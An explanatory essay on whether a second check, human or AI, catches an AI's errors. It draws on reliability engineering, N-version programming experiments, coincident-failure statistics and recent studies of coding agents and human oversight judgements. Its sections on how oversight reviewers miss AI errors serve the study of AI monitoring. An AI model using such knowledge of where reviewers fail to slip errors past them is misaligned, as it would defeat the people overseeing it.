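# Does a human in the loop protect against correlated AI errors?

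## What a second check has to do to add protection

A human in the loop is a person who reviews or approves an AI system's output before it takes effect. For example, a programmer might read a model's code before it goes live, or a doctor might sign off on a machine's reading of a scan. Some organisations use a second AI model, or a panel of them, as the reviewer instead. All of these checks are meant to stop the AI's errors before they do harm. They do so only if the checker is right on the cases where the AI is wrong, however accurate the checker is on other cases.

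Engineers who build aircraft, railway signals and nuclear plants have worked on this problem for decades, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

### Spare parts and second designs

Redundancy means having more than one component do or check the same task. It works well against wear because bearings crack and circuits burn out more or less by chance. Two pumps of the same make rarely break at the same time, so the spare can take over.

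Design faults are another matter, because every copy of a design contains them. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that a program which fails once on a given input will go on failing on that input until someone removes the fault. Two identical copies that receive the same input therefore fail together. (Copies are not quite useless. In one line of fault-tolerant computers, made by Tandem, two copies of the software ran on loosely linked machines, and the arrangement survived 82% of software-caused failures, since many of those failures needed a precise internal state that the two machines did not share.)

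The European rocket Ariane 5 is the standard example of a failed backup. On its maiden flight, on 4 June 1996, it veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measure attitude and movement, with one active and the other running as a backup. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two had identical hardware and identical software, most of it taken from the earlier Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and a number that depended on that speed grew too large for the 16-bit format the software tried to convert it to. The conversion was part of a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off. It had no protection against such a large number, so the active unit shut down. The flight computer could not switch to the backup,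 which had shut down for the same reason one data cycle (72 milliseconds) earlier. The computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The Board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Switching off a unit and turning to its twin is sensible if the unit has broken by chance, but on flight 501 the rule switched off two healthy units.

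Engineers' usual remedy is diversity, which means making redundant components different in the hope that they fail on different cases. Electropedia's *diversity* (2014), an entry in the international electrical engineering vocabulary, gives its purpose as a defence against common cause failure, where one cause makes several components fail. An aircraft may carry instruments that estimate its altitude from different physical principles, and a manufacturer may have two teams write the same control program in different languages. Different software might have saved Ariane 5, but the specification for the units left out the Ariane 5 trajectory and required a shutdown after any such error, so a second team working from the same document could have built the same failure again.

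The word "independent" has two meanings here. Two teams work independently if they do not talk to each other, while two components fail independently if one's failure on a case does not change the other's chance of failing on it. Littlewood and colleagues stress that working independently does not guarantee failing independently. A person and a language model differ in origin and construction about as much as any two components could, but whether they fail on different cases is still an open question for any given task, and only a record of who was right on which case can settle it.

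### Four possible outcomes

Suppose an AI errs on 50 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer, tested on errors from many sources, misses 10% of them. Suppose the reviewer also wrongly rejects 10% of correct work, so that 100 of the reviewer's 1,000 verdicts are wrong. Each case then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the AI is right and whether the reviewer is right.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
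|---|---|---|
| **AI right (950 cases)** | Correct output passes: 855 if failures are independent, 880 if they are shared | False alarm: 95 if independent, 70 if shared |
| **AI wrong (50 cases)** | Error caught: 45 if independent, 20 if shared | Error escapes: 5 if independent, 30 if shared |

The bottom right cell holds the coincident failures, the cases on which both fail. Even if failures are independent, some can still coincide. The joint rate is then the product of the separate rates, so 5% times 10% gives 0.5%, or 5 cases in 1,000.

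Now suppose the reviewer finds this AI's errors hard to see and misses 60% of them. Then 30 errors escape, six times as many as before. The table keeps the reviewer's total of wrong verdicts at 100, so false alarms fall from 95 to 70. The reviewer's overall accuracy is 90% under both assumptions, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two situations.

The conditional miss rate, the share of the AI's errors that the checker misses, distinguishes the two assumptions. It is 10% under the first and 60% under the second. Multiplying it by the AI's error rate gives the exact rate of uncaught errors, without assuming that the checker's errors are independent of the AI's.

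Overall accuracy can even rank a worse reviewer above a better one. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right on 950 of the 1,000 cases, or 95%, but catches none of the 50 errors. A reviewer with 90% accuracy may catch 45 of them.

A similar reversal appears in real data. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to AI oversight, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. They took the most common answer of three raters as the human answer. In one condition, an AI assistant split each task into parts and usually filled in suggested answers. Overall human accuracy was 62.5% without the assistant and 64.5% with it. On the questions that Google's Gemini model got wrong, however, human accuracy was 36.2% without the assistant and 21.8%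 with it, so the conditional miss rate rose from about 64% to 78%. A team that tracked only overall accuracy would have recorded an improvement. The researchers did not establish that they had assigned raters to conditions at random, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

The conditional miss rate leaves out false alarms. These take up time, and if the reviewer's verdict replaces the AI's, each one turns a right answer into a wrong one.

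### Measures of shared failure

The conditional miss rate describes how many errors get through. Three other measures describe how much the failures of two or more checkers overlap, and each leaves something out.

The coincident-failure ratio is the observed joint failure rate divided by the rate expected if failures were independent. A value of 1 means the failures are independent, a value above 1 means they are correlated, and a value below 1 means joint failures are rarer than under independence because the checkers tend to fail on different cases. In the example, the ratio is 30 divided by 5, or 6. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives an equivalent form that is easier to test, which is the reviewer's miss rate on this AI's own errors divided by the reviewer's miss rate on planted errors from elsewhere. Here that is 60% over 10%. The planted errors need to be about as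 hard to spot as the AI's own, or the ratio will partly measure the difference in difficulty.

A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee safety. A careless reviewer who misses 60% of all errors, whoever makes them, is independent of the AI but still lets through the same 30. Ratios are also hard to compare across tasks, because the separate error rates limit how high they can go. If a reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the ratio cannot exceed 10. In the data of Shi and colleagues, raters without assistance were wrong on 37.5% of questions, Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 34.7%, and both were wrong on 22.0%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 13.0%, so the ratio is 1.7. That is well below 6, but the human answer was still wrong on 63% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, slightly worse than the reviewer in the example.

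Error correlation, written φ (phi), is the correlation between two checkers' right-or-wrong records on the same cases. It is 0 when there is no association and 1 when they fail on exactly the same cases. For two checkers with error rates e₁ and e₂, *SpecLook* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, sets out how φ determines the joint error rate:

joint error rate = e₁e₂ + φσ₁σ₂, where σ = √(e(1 − e)) for each checker.

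The first term is what independence would give, and the second is the excess. For the reviewer who lets 30 of the AI's 50 errors through, φ is 0.38. Many readers would call that a moderate correlation, even though this reviewer misses most of the AI's errors. The figure looks moderate partly because φ can reach 1 only if the two error rates are equal. If this reviewer had missed all 50 errors, with the same 100 wrong verdicts in total, φ would still have been only 0.69.

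The formula also explains how a pair can make more joint errors even when the checker becomes more accurate, if φ rises enough. In a test on 6,294 questions, *SpecLook* reports that giving the second of two models a shared view of the image cut that model's error rate from 18.7% to 15.5%. But φ rose from 0.43 to 0.54, and the rate at which both models were wrong rose by 0.41 percentage points, because the second model improved mostly on questions the first already got right.

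φ is also a weak measure for approval decisions because it pools false alarms with missed errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives separate estimates for good items, which a judge should approve, and bad items, which a judge should reject. The dependence between two AI judges can differ between good and bad items. Escapes come only from bad items, so a low overall φ can hide heavy overlap in the errors both judges miss.

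With three or more checkers, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together. For example, three checkers could face four equally common kinds of case. In one arrangement, all three fail on the first kind, and a different one fails alone on each of the others. In another, none fails on the first kind, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In both arrangements, each checker is wrong half the time and each pair is jointly wrong a quarter of the time, so φ is zero for every pair. But all three fail together on a quarter of cases in the first arrangement and on none in the second.

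The all-wrong rate, β, is the share of cases on which every member of a group is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more members, no set of pairwise correlations can determine β. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models Chen tested failed on the same 17, a β of 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small base, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Any rule that returns one of the members' answers, whether by voting or by choosing which member to trust, can be right on at most 1 − β of cases.

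A group of models can have a high ceiling and still score well below it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, so β was 1.6%. A majority vote of the 15 scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and the correct minority lost the vote.

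### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who argue for a second check often conflate three claims, each of which can be true even if the next is false. The first is that a second check helps, the second is that it helps as much as multiplying the error rates would suggest, and the third is that a human helps more than another model would.

Whether the check helps depends on what happens after a disagreement. If an objection only sends the case for a closer look, the reviewer who misses 60% of the AI's errors still helps, cutting undetected errors from 50 to 30. If the task is a yes-or-no decision and the reviewer always has the final say, there are 100 wrong decisions, compared with 50 without a reviewer. Shi and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. Human raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, while the reverse was true on 15.5%, so always preferring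 the human answer would have lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points.

The claim that failure rates multiply is much stronger, and software engineers have the longest experience with it. Littlewood and colleagues hold that someone has to measure a pair of programs together, because two programs that each fail once in 1,000 uses won't necessarily fail together only once in a million. In all the controlled experiments they knew of, systems with several versions of a program were on average more reliable than single versions. But the best-known of those experiments, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, found far more joint failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. In the worked example, a manager who multiplied would plan for 5 escapes and get 30.

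Ghanem concedes that a need for independent checking doesn't establish a need for a human. A second model that missed only 40% of the first one's errors would let 20 through, fewer than the 30 that the human reviewer lets through. A fair comparison needs the share of the same AI's errors that each reviewer misses. Shi and colleagues provide some evidence in favor of people. They measured a φ of 0.41 between people and models, against 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Human and model answers were both wrong on 21 to 22% of questions, while the two models were both wrong on 25%. The advantage is real but modest, and it comes from committees of three paid raters on tasks that the researchers picked because models still did badly on them. The raters also worked without seeing an AI's answer. Ghanem argues that independence is a property of a pair, not of either member, and a reviewer who reads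 the AI's verdict first may start to follow it, a tendency called automation bias.

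## Whether independently written programs fail independently

N-version programming means writing several programs separately from one specification, running them together and taking the majority output. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed it in 1978 as the software counterpart of spare hardware. Three programs is the usual minimum, since two that disagree give no majority.

Suppose three programs vote on each output, and each program fails on one input in 1,000. The vote can go wrong only if at least two of them fail on the same input. If failures are independent, each of the three possible pairs fails together once in a million inputs, so the vote fails on about three inputs in a million. That makes the group over 300 times as reliable as any one program. Avizienis suggested in 1984 that engineers might build highly reliable systems this way, and save money, by combining programs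 that had not been formally tested. By then, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. Swedish State Railways used pairs of programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red whenever the programs' outputs differed.

All of this depended on separately written programs failing on different inputs, which nobody had properly tested. In two earlier experiments, researchers accepted an output as correct whenever two programs agreed on it, so they could easily have missed a mistake that both programs made.

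### The experiment of 1986

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. They sent questions about the specification by email, and if a question exposed a flaw in it, every programmer received the correction.

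The task came from an aerospace company. Each program read simulated radar echoes, given as up to 100 points on a flat plane, and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. It checked 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the results using "and" and "or" rules. Each program had to return 241 yes-or-no values. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its values differed from those of a reference program.

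Each program had to get its own set of 200 randomly generated cases right to enter the experiment. The sets were different because testing every program on the same cases might have removed the same faults from all of them. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random cases. Knight and Leveson equated these to about 20 years of operation, assuming that something unusual appears on the radar every ten minutes.

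Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst, version 22, failed 9,656 times, just over half of the 18,962 total failures. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

Knight and Leveson compared that count with the number to expect under independence. If program i fails on a share pᵢ of cases, and failures are independent, the chances that none fails and that exactly one fails are:

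P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The chance of a coincident failure on any one case is whatever remains, P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over n cases, the number of coincident failures K should then fall close to nP. The test statistic measures how far away it actually falls, in standard deviations:

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

A z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Knight and Leveson got 100.51.

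They did not print the expected number, but we can calculate it from their failure counts. If two programs fail independently, f and g times in a million cases, the expected number of joint failures is f × g / 1,000,000. The total over all 351 pairs is 127.7. This counts an input more than once if three or more programs fail on it, and correcting for that leaves about 127. (The published z corresponds to 126, and the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) also gives 127.) The coincident-failure ratio is therefore 1,255 divided by 127, or almost 10.

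The ratio is an average over very different pairs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3. Version 20 would therefore have given no protection as a check on version 8 when version 8 was wrong. Other pairs never failed together.

Majority voting among three programs still reduced failures. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) averaged over every possible group of three and found about 37 majority failures per million cases, against 698 failures for a single program, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about one majority failure per million, an improvement of more than 600-fold. Multiplying the programs' failure rates, which assumes independence,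 would therefore have underestimated majority failures by a factor of more than 30.

### Mistakes in common

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. One of these shared faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, because the rest of the code differed, but whenever the second program failed, so did the first.

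A shared mistake doesn't always produce shared failures. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves. That is true in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to use a comparison routine of limited precision, and the two methods gave different answers in borderline cases. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs. Conversely, Knight and Leveson reported in a later paper that many of the faults that made programs fail together had looked unrelated, and some were in entirely different parts of the programs. Reading two programs for similar bugs is therefore a poor way to predict how often they will fail together.

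Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had given them the most trouble. Knight and Leveson also suggested that compilers and testing catch one-off slips but leave shared misconceptions undetected. They did not blame the specification, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities.

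### The dispute

Avizienis, of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students criticized the experiment over the following years. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The broadest objection was that the experiment had not used N-version programming. Avizienis described a "casual programming process" with "classroom programmers", and said that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published definition, and that their programs failed on 0.07% of cases on average, compared with 27% in one of UCLA's own experiments. They conceded that the UCLA test cases may have been chosen for difficulty, so the comparison doesn't prove much. They argued more convincingly that nobody had data showing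 that a stricter process reduces coincident failures.

Critics also called the 200-case test far too small for safety-critical software. Knight and Leveson answered that it was only an entry requirement, in addition to the programmers' own testing. They cited Timothy Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. People who design tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

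The critics' evidence came from a UCLA experiment in which six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. But this is a count of faults, and the UCLA group had not published how often the programs failed together. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed the algorithms, which made the six designs nearly the same. Their own specification left the choice of algorithm open.

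Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a group gives a wrong result only if a majority fails in the same way. If two programs produce different wrong answers, there is no majority, which shows that something has gone wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no output when it should has also failed. They are right about a flight-control system, which has to keep flying the aircraft. But Joseph has a point about systems that can safely stop. A railway can turn its signals red, and an organisation that reviews AI output can hold a disputed case for further review.

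The objection about using students is harder to dismiss, because none of the university experiments used professional teams. However, one Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, and their program shared failures with one by a Virginia student who had none. This suggests that professional experience doesn't necessarily prevent shared failures, but it is only one case.

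Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gave a subtler reason to doubt that the missile task is typical. When a program joins several conditions with "or", any true condition makes the result true, so an error in one condition can show only when all the others are false. That happens on the same inputs in both programs, so two programs with unrelated internal errors will reveal them together. The missile task has many such rules, and Bishop estimated that this effect alone could raise coincident failures 10-fold or 100-fold, which would make the task something of a worst case. The failures are still real, and Bishop notes that most programs hide internal errors to some extent, but the estimate is a good reason not to apply the factor of 10 to other tasks.

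Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics supposed. They concluded that the programs did not fail independently in this one application, and that engineers should not calculate a system's reliability by assuming independence. They objected most to using the method to claim extreme reliability, such as the rate of no more than one failure in a billion flight hours that regulators expect of critical aircraft systems.

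### The NASA experiment

A larger experiment led by NASA partly settled the matter. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues reported it in 1991 in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Sixty programmers at four universities developed and certified 20 versions of a program that calculates an aerospace vehicle's acceleration from sensors, some of which may be faulty. The development method was close to UCLA's, and John Kelly, one of the critics, was a co-author. The task is also mostly arithmetic, which leaves little room for the masking effect that Bishop described.

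The programs still failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. According to Bishop, several contained nearly identical faults because their programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem. Although ten of the 20 programs had no known faults, the average group of three still failed about a quarter as often as a single program.

Groups varied widely around that average. Between 60% and 80% of the possible groups, depending on the operating mode, masked every failure. About 10% of the possible groups reduced failures by a fifth or less, because they contained programs with similar faults. The owner of a group can't tell which kind it is without measuring it.

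Two quite different faults, both in the part of the program that selects which sensors to rely on, also produced many joint failures. One program might rely on too many sensors and another on too few, but both tended to fail when a sensor's status changed, so their bursts of failures coincided.

### Three ordinary programs or one good one

By the mid-1990s nobody could reasonably assume that independently written programs fail independently, but Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that writing several and taking a vote was still worth paying for. Three programs cost roughly three times as much as one, so the fair comparison is with a single program given the whole budget. Hatton held that several ordinary programs would together be more reliable than even a state-of-the-art single program, despite their shared failures, and that the advantage would be greatest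 where failure is expensive.

Suppose that spending the whole budget on one program cuts its failures tenfold. Voting is better if it cuts them by more than that. The 19-fold gain from the 1986 programs would support Hatton's case for voting, but with the average fourfold gain in the NASA experiment, the single program would be better.

Littlewood and colleagues questioned Hatton's further assumption that the gain from voting grows as the individual programs get better. To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst programs from the 1986 data one at a time. Without version 22, the gain fell from 19-fold to 11-fold, and after four removals it was 7-fold. It then rose unevenly, and after nine to 16 removals it was between 25-fold and 92-fold. In the NASA data, they compared six operating states, each with different simulated sensor failures, and the gain was mostly smaller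 in states where single programs were more reliable. It was only about 2-fold in the state where they were most reliable, and 64-fold in a state where they failed far more often. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to test Hatton's assumption, but the data are enough to show that better programs do not always bring a larger gain from voting.

Others disagree with Hatton. In 2001, the engineer Lui Sha asked how best to use a fixed amount of development time. According to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), his answer was almost always to build a single reliable program.

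Bishop compares a single program with a group of three that vote, where each program has a chance p of having no faults. The chance that at least two of the three have no faults, so that they can outvote the third whatever it does, is p²(3 − 2p). If p is 50%, this is also 50%, and the group is no safer than a single program. If p is 90%, the risk falls from 10% to about 3%, and if p is 99%, it falls about 30-fold. The formula is pessimistic, because it treats any two faulty programs as if they failed together. Still, it implies that voting helps most when each program is probably fault-free already, so a vote may not make up for poor programs.

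If the system can safely stop when its programs disagree, two programs are enough. The pair is unsafe only if both are faulty, which has a probability of (1 − p)². When p is 50%, the risk is 25%, half that of the voting group.

### Coding agents and the same specification

Because of its cost, N-version programming was used mostly in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs by themselves, have removed much of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original 1986 specification to 23 language models running in five agent products, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They asked each model for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case entry test like the one in the original experiment. Most of the others produced no usable program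 or one that crashed immediately.

On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But 429 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, 3.7 times the 115 expected if the programs failed independently (z = 29.20). Using different programming languages did little to make their failures independent. Of the 146 different-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 had two programs that failed on exactly the same inputs (φ = 1).

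One geometric mistake caused most of this. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be far bigger. For example, if two points are 2 units apart and the third is 0.1 units off the middle of the line between them, a circle of radius 1 contains all three, but the circle through them has a radius of about 5. A program with this mistake would wrongly conclude that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 1.

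Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and found that voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. They call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy. The figures look less encouraging compared with those from 1986.

| | Knight and Leveson, 27 students' programs | Ron and colleagues, 48 agents' programs |
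|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
| Average failures per million, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs with coincident failures | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Coincident-failure ratio | 9.9 | 3.7 |
| Average failures per million, three programs voting | 37 | 131 |
| The same, expected under independence | 1.1 | 0.3 |

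The agents' programs were better individually, and their coincident-failure ratio was lower. Yet groups of three student programs failed less than a third as often as groups of three agent programs. This comparison is rough because Ron and colleagues drew inputs uniformly at random, while the 1986 inputs followed a profile that Boeing engineers considered realistic. The coincident-failure ratio doesn't reflect the student groups' advantage because it counts an input once, whether two programs fail on it or 18 do. In 1986, a typical coincident failure involved two to four of the 27 programs. In 2026, nearly all coincident failures involved a large block of programs with the same fault, and a group of three drawn from the pool often contained two programs from that block.

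The size of the block follows from the published figures. Suppose 18 of the 48 programs, including the worst one, all fail on the same 419 inputs, two others both fail on another 10, and no other failures coincide. This reproduces the average of 130.99 failures for groups of three, the 11,844 groups that never failed, and the 115.36 expected coincidences, all to the last published digit.

It also lets readers work out where the gain from voting came from. The worst program failed on 10,469 inputs, and on 10,050 of them it failed alone, so the other two programs in any group of three outvoted it. Spread over 48 programs, those 10,050 failures add 209 to the single-program average. Voting lowered the average by 256, so about four-fifths of the gain came from outvoting one very bad program. Without that program, the average is 173 for a single program and about 123 for a group of three, so voting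 cuts failures by 29% instead of 66%. In the 1986 data, by contrast, most of the gain remains when version 22 is removed.

A longer entry test would have caught the bad program with less effort, provided someone had a reference to test against. The program failed on about 1% of cases, so it had a 12% chance of passing a 200-case test but less than one chance in 30,000 of passing a 1,000-case test. It also lowered the ratio of observed to expected coincident failures, because a program that fails often raises the number expected under independence. Without it, the expected number drops from 115 to 31 while the observed number stays at 429, so the ratio rises from 3.7 to about 14.

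Choosing a better program would have achieved more than voting did. All 11 Codex programs that passed the entry test ran the million cases without failing. But Ron and colleagues knew this only afterwards, and a user without a reference program couldn't have told these programs from the others in advance. Voting does offer some protection against a bad choice, since 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

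Knight and Leveson saw no ambiguity in the specification that would explain their programs' shared faults, while Ron and colleagues, using the same specification, trace most errors to places where it is difficult or ambiguous. Most of this apparent disagreement is about how to label the faults. The circle mistake is an error in geometry, made where the specification is hard but clear. The ambiguity that Ron and colleagues describe is whether to measure an angle from the inside or the outside. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the limited-precision comparison routine gives different answers in borderline cases. This closely resembles the cosine mistake of 1986, which Knight and Leveson attributed to the programmers' poor grasp of numerical analysis.

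The specification was unusually clean because an earlier group of programmers had already run into its problems. Bishop describes a German experiment with software for shutting down a nuclear reactor, in which 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of those were specification faults. Testing had removed most of the coding errors but few of the specification faults, which separate teams are likely to share.

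### A wider test with twelve models

The missile program is a single task, and each combination of agent, model and language had only one attempt at it. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages. They used three styles of prompt (a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution) and generated five programs for each combination. After discarding the 41% of programs that failed a basic check, they ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem.

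For each pair of programs, the study compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance from their separate failure counts. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected. Redundancy was weaker on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where an engineer would most want it. There the figure was 72%, and the average excess of shared failures was also larger.

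They then measured redundancy effectiveness, which is the reliability that voting added divided by what it would have added if the programs had failed independently. Reliability here means the chance of passing every test for a problem. It rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. These gains were 0.43 and 0.44 of what independence would have allowed, so going from three programs to five brought the groups hardly any closer to independence.

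Using different models mattered most. When all the programs in a group came from one model, effectiveness was only 0.27 for three programs and 0.24 for five. It was 0.37 when they shared a programming language and 0.41 to 0.42 when they shared a prompt style, barely below the 0.44 of mixed groups. Asking the same model again in different words therefore added almost nothing. The most complementary pair of models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five.

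These fractions depend on the choice of problems and on the baseline. Nogueira and colleagues dropped problems that nearly all programs solved and problems that most failed, and their baseline for independence assumes that all tests within a category are equally hard. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from tests that are hard for all the programs, though a user loses the same protection whatever the cause. They also left out the largest models of the time. The stronger models they tested failed in more distinctive ways than the weaker ones, so newer models may do better when combined with others. However, samples from the same strong model still failed together.

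Counting shared test failures can also make programs look more different than they are. The researchers read about 650 faulty programs from 15 of the problems. In one problem, which asks whether values on a grid connect, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests. Most of these programs had the same flaw. They judged by overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignored how the values were laid out. This flaw made different programs fail different tests. Eleven of the 34 programs came from a single small model.

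At least for these twelve models, the answer to Hatton's question was one good version, because no combination did better than the best model alone. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the strongest pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. Nogueira and colleagues advise developers to measure their best single model before paying for several.

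## Why failures coincide even without contact

Knight and Leveson suggested that separate teams make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee had already modeled this idea mathematically for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). In their model, separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams work in isolation.

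### Inputs of unequal difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee treat writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that a development process could produce. The process includes the specification, tools, testing and the kind of people who do the work. The difficulty function, θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input x. If 3% of the possible programs fail on x, θ(x) is 0.03.

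Two teams that work separately make two separate draws. On any one input x, their programs therefore fail independently, and both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows in advance which input will come next, so the overall failure rates are averages over all inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs. If E stands for this average, one program fails at the rate E[θ] and both fail together at the rate E[θ²].

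The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, and the difference between them is the variance:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate under independence. Dividing both sides by it gives the coincident-failure ratio:

ratio = 1 + Var(θ) / (E[θ])²

The variance is zero only if all the inputs that occur in use are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

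Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with a difficulty of 0.001, and 10% are hard, with a difficulty of 0.05. Then:

E[θ] = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059

E[θ²] = 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.000251

Two programs both fail on about 251 inputs in a million, 7.2 times the roughly 35 (0.0059²) expected if their failures were independent. All but one of those 251 are hard inputs.

We can reach the same result by treating one program's failure as evidence about the input. Before the first program runs, the second has a 0.59% chance of failing. If the first program fails, the input is probably hard, since hard inputs cause 85% of its failures. The second program's chance of failing on that input is therefore 4.3%. The chance rises because both programs receive the same input, not because one influences the other.

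The ratio depends on how unevenly difficulty is spread, so it would still be 7.2 if every difficulty in the example fell tenfold. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with a hypothetical process in which 99% of inputs cause none of the possible programs to fail, and no input causes more than a tenth of them to fail. A single program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but in their model it takes 17 programs.

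Adding programs can make a majority vote less reliable. If 60% of possible programs fail on some input, a vote of three fails on it 65% of the time and a vote of five 68% of the time. As the number of voters grows, the vote becomes almost certain to fail on any input that makes more than half of the possible programs fail. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, reliability peaked at seven programs and fell as more were added. If no input makes more than half of the possible programs fail, voting does not increase the average failure rate.

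### Two processes with different weaknesses

Both programs in this model come from the same process, so the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to two processes, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. On a given input, both programs fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaged over inputs, the joint failure rate is:

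E[θAθB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easier for B. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so programs from two different processes could in principle fail together less often than if they failed independently.

Suppose process A has the difficulties in the earlier example, while B does slightly better on A's hard inputs than on its easy ones:

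| | Easy for A (90% of inputs) | Hard for A (10% of inputs) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for A | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0059 |
| Difficulty for B | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0059 |

The joint failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.006 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.005, or about 30 inputs in a million. If the failures were independent, it would be 35 in a million, so the ratio is 0.87.

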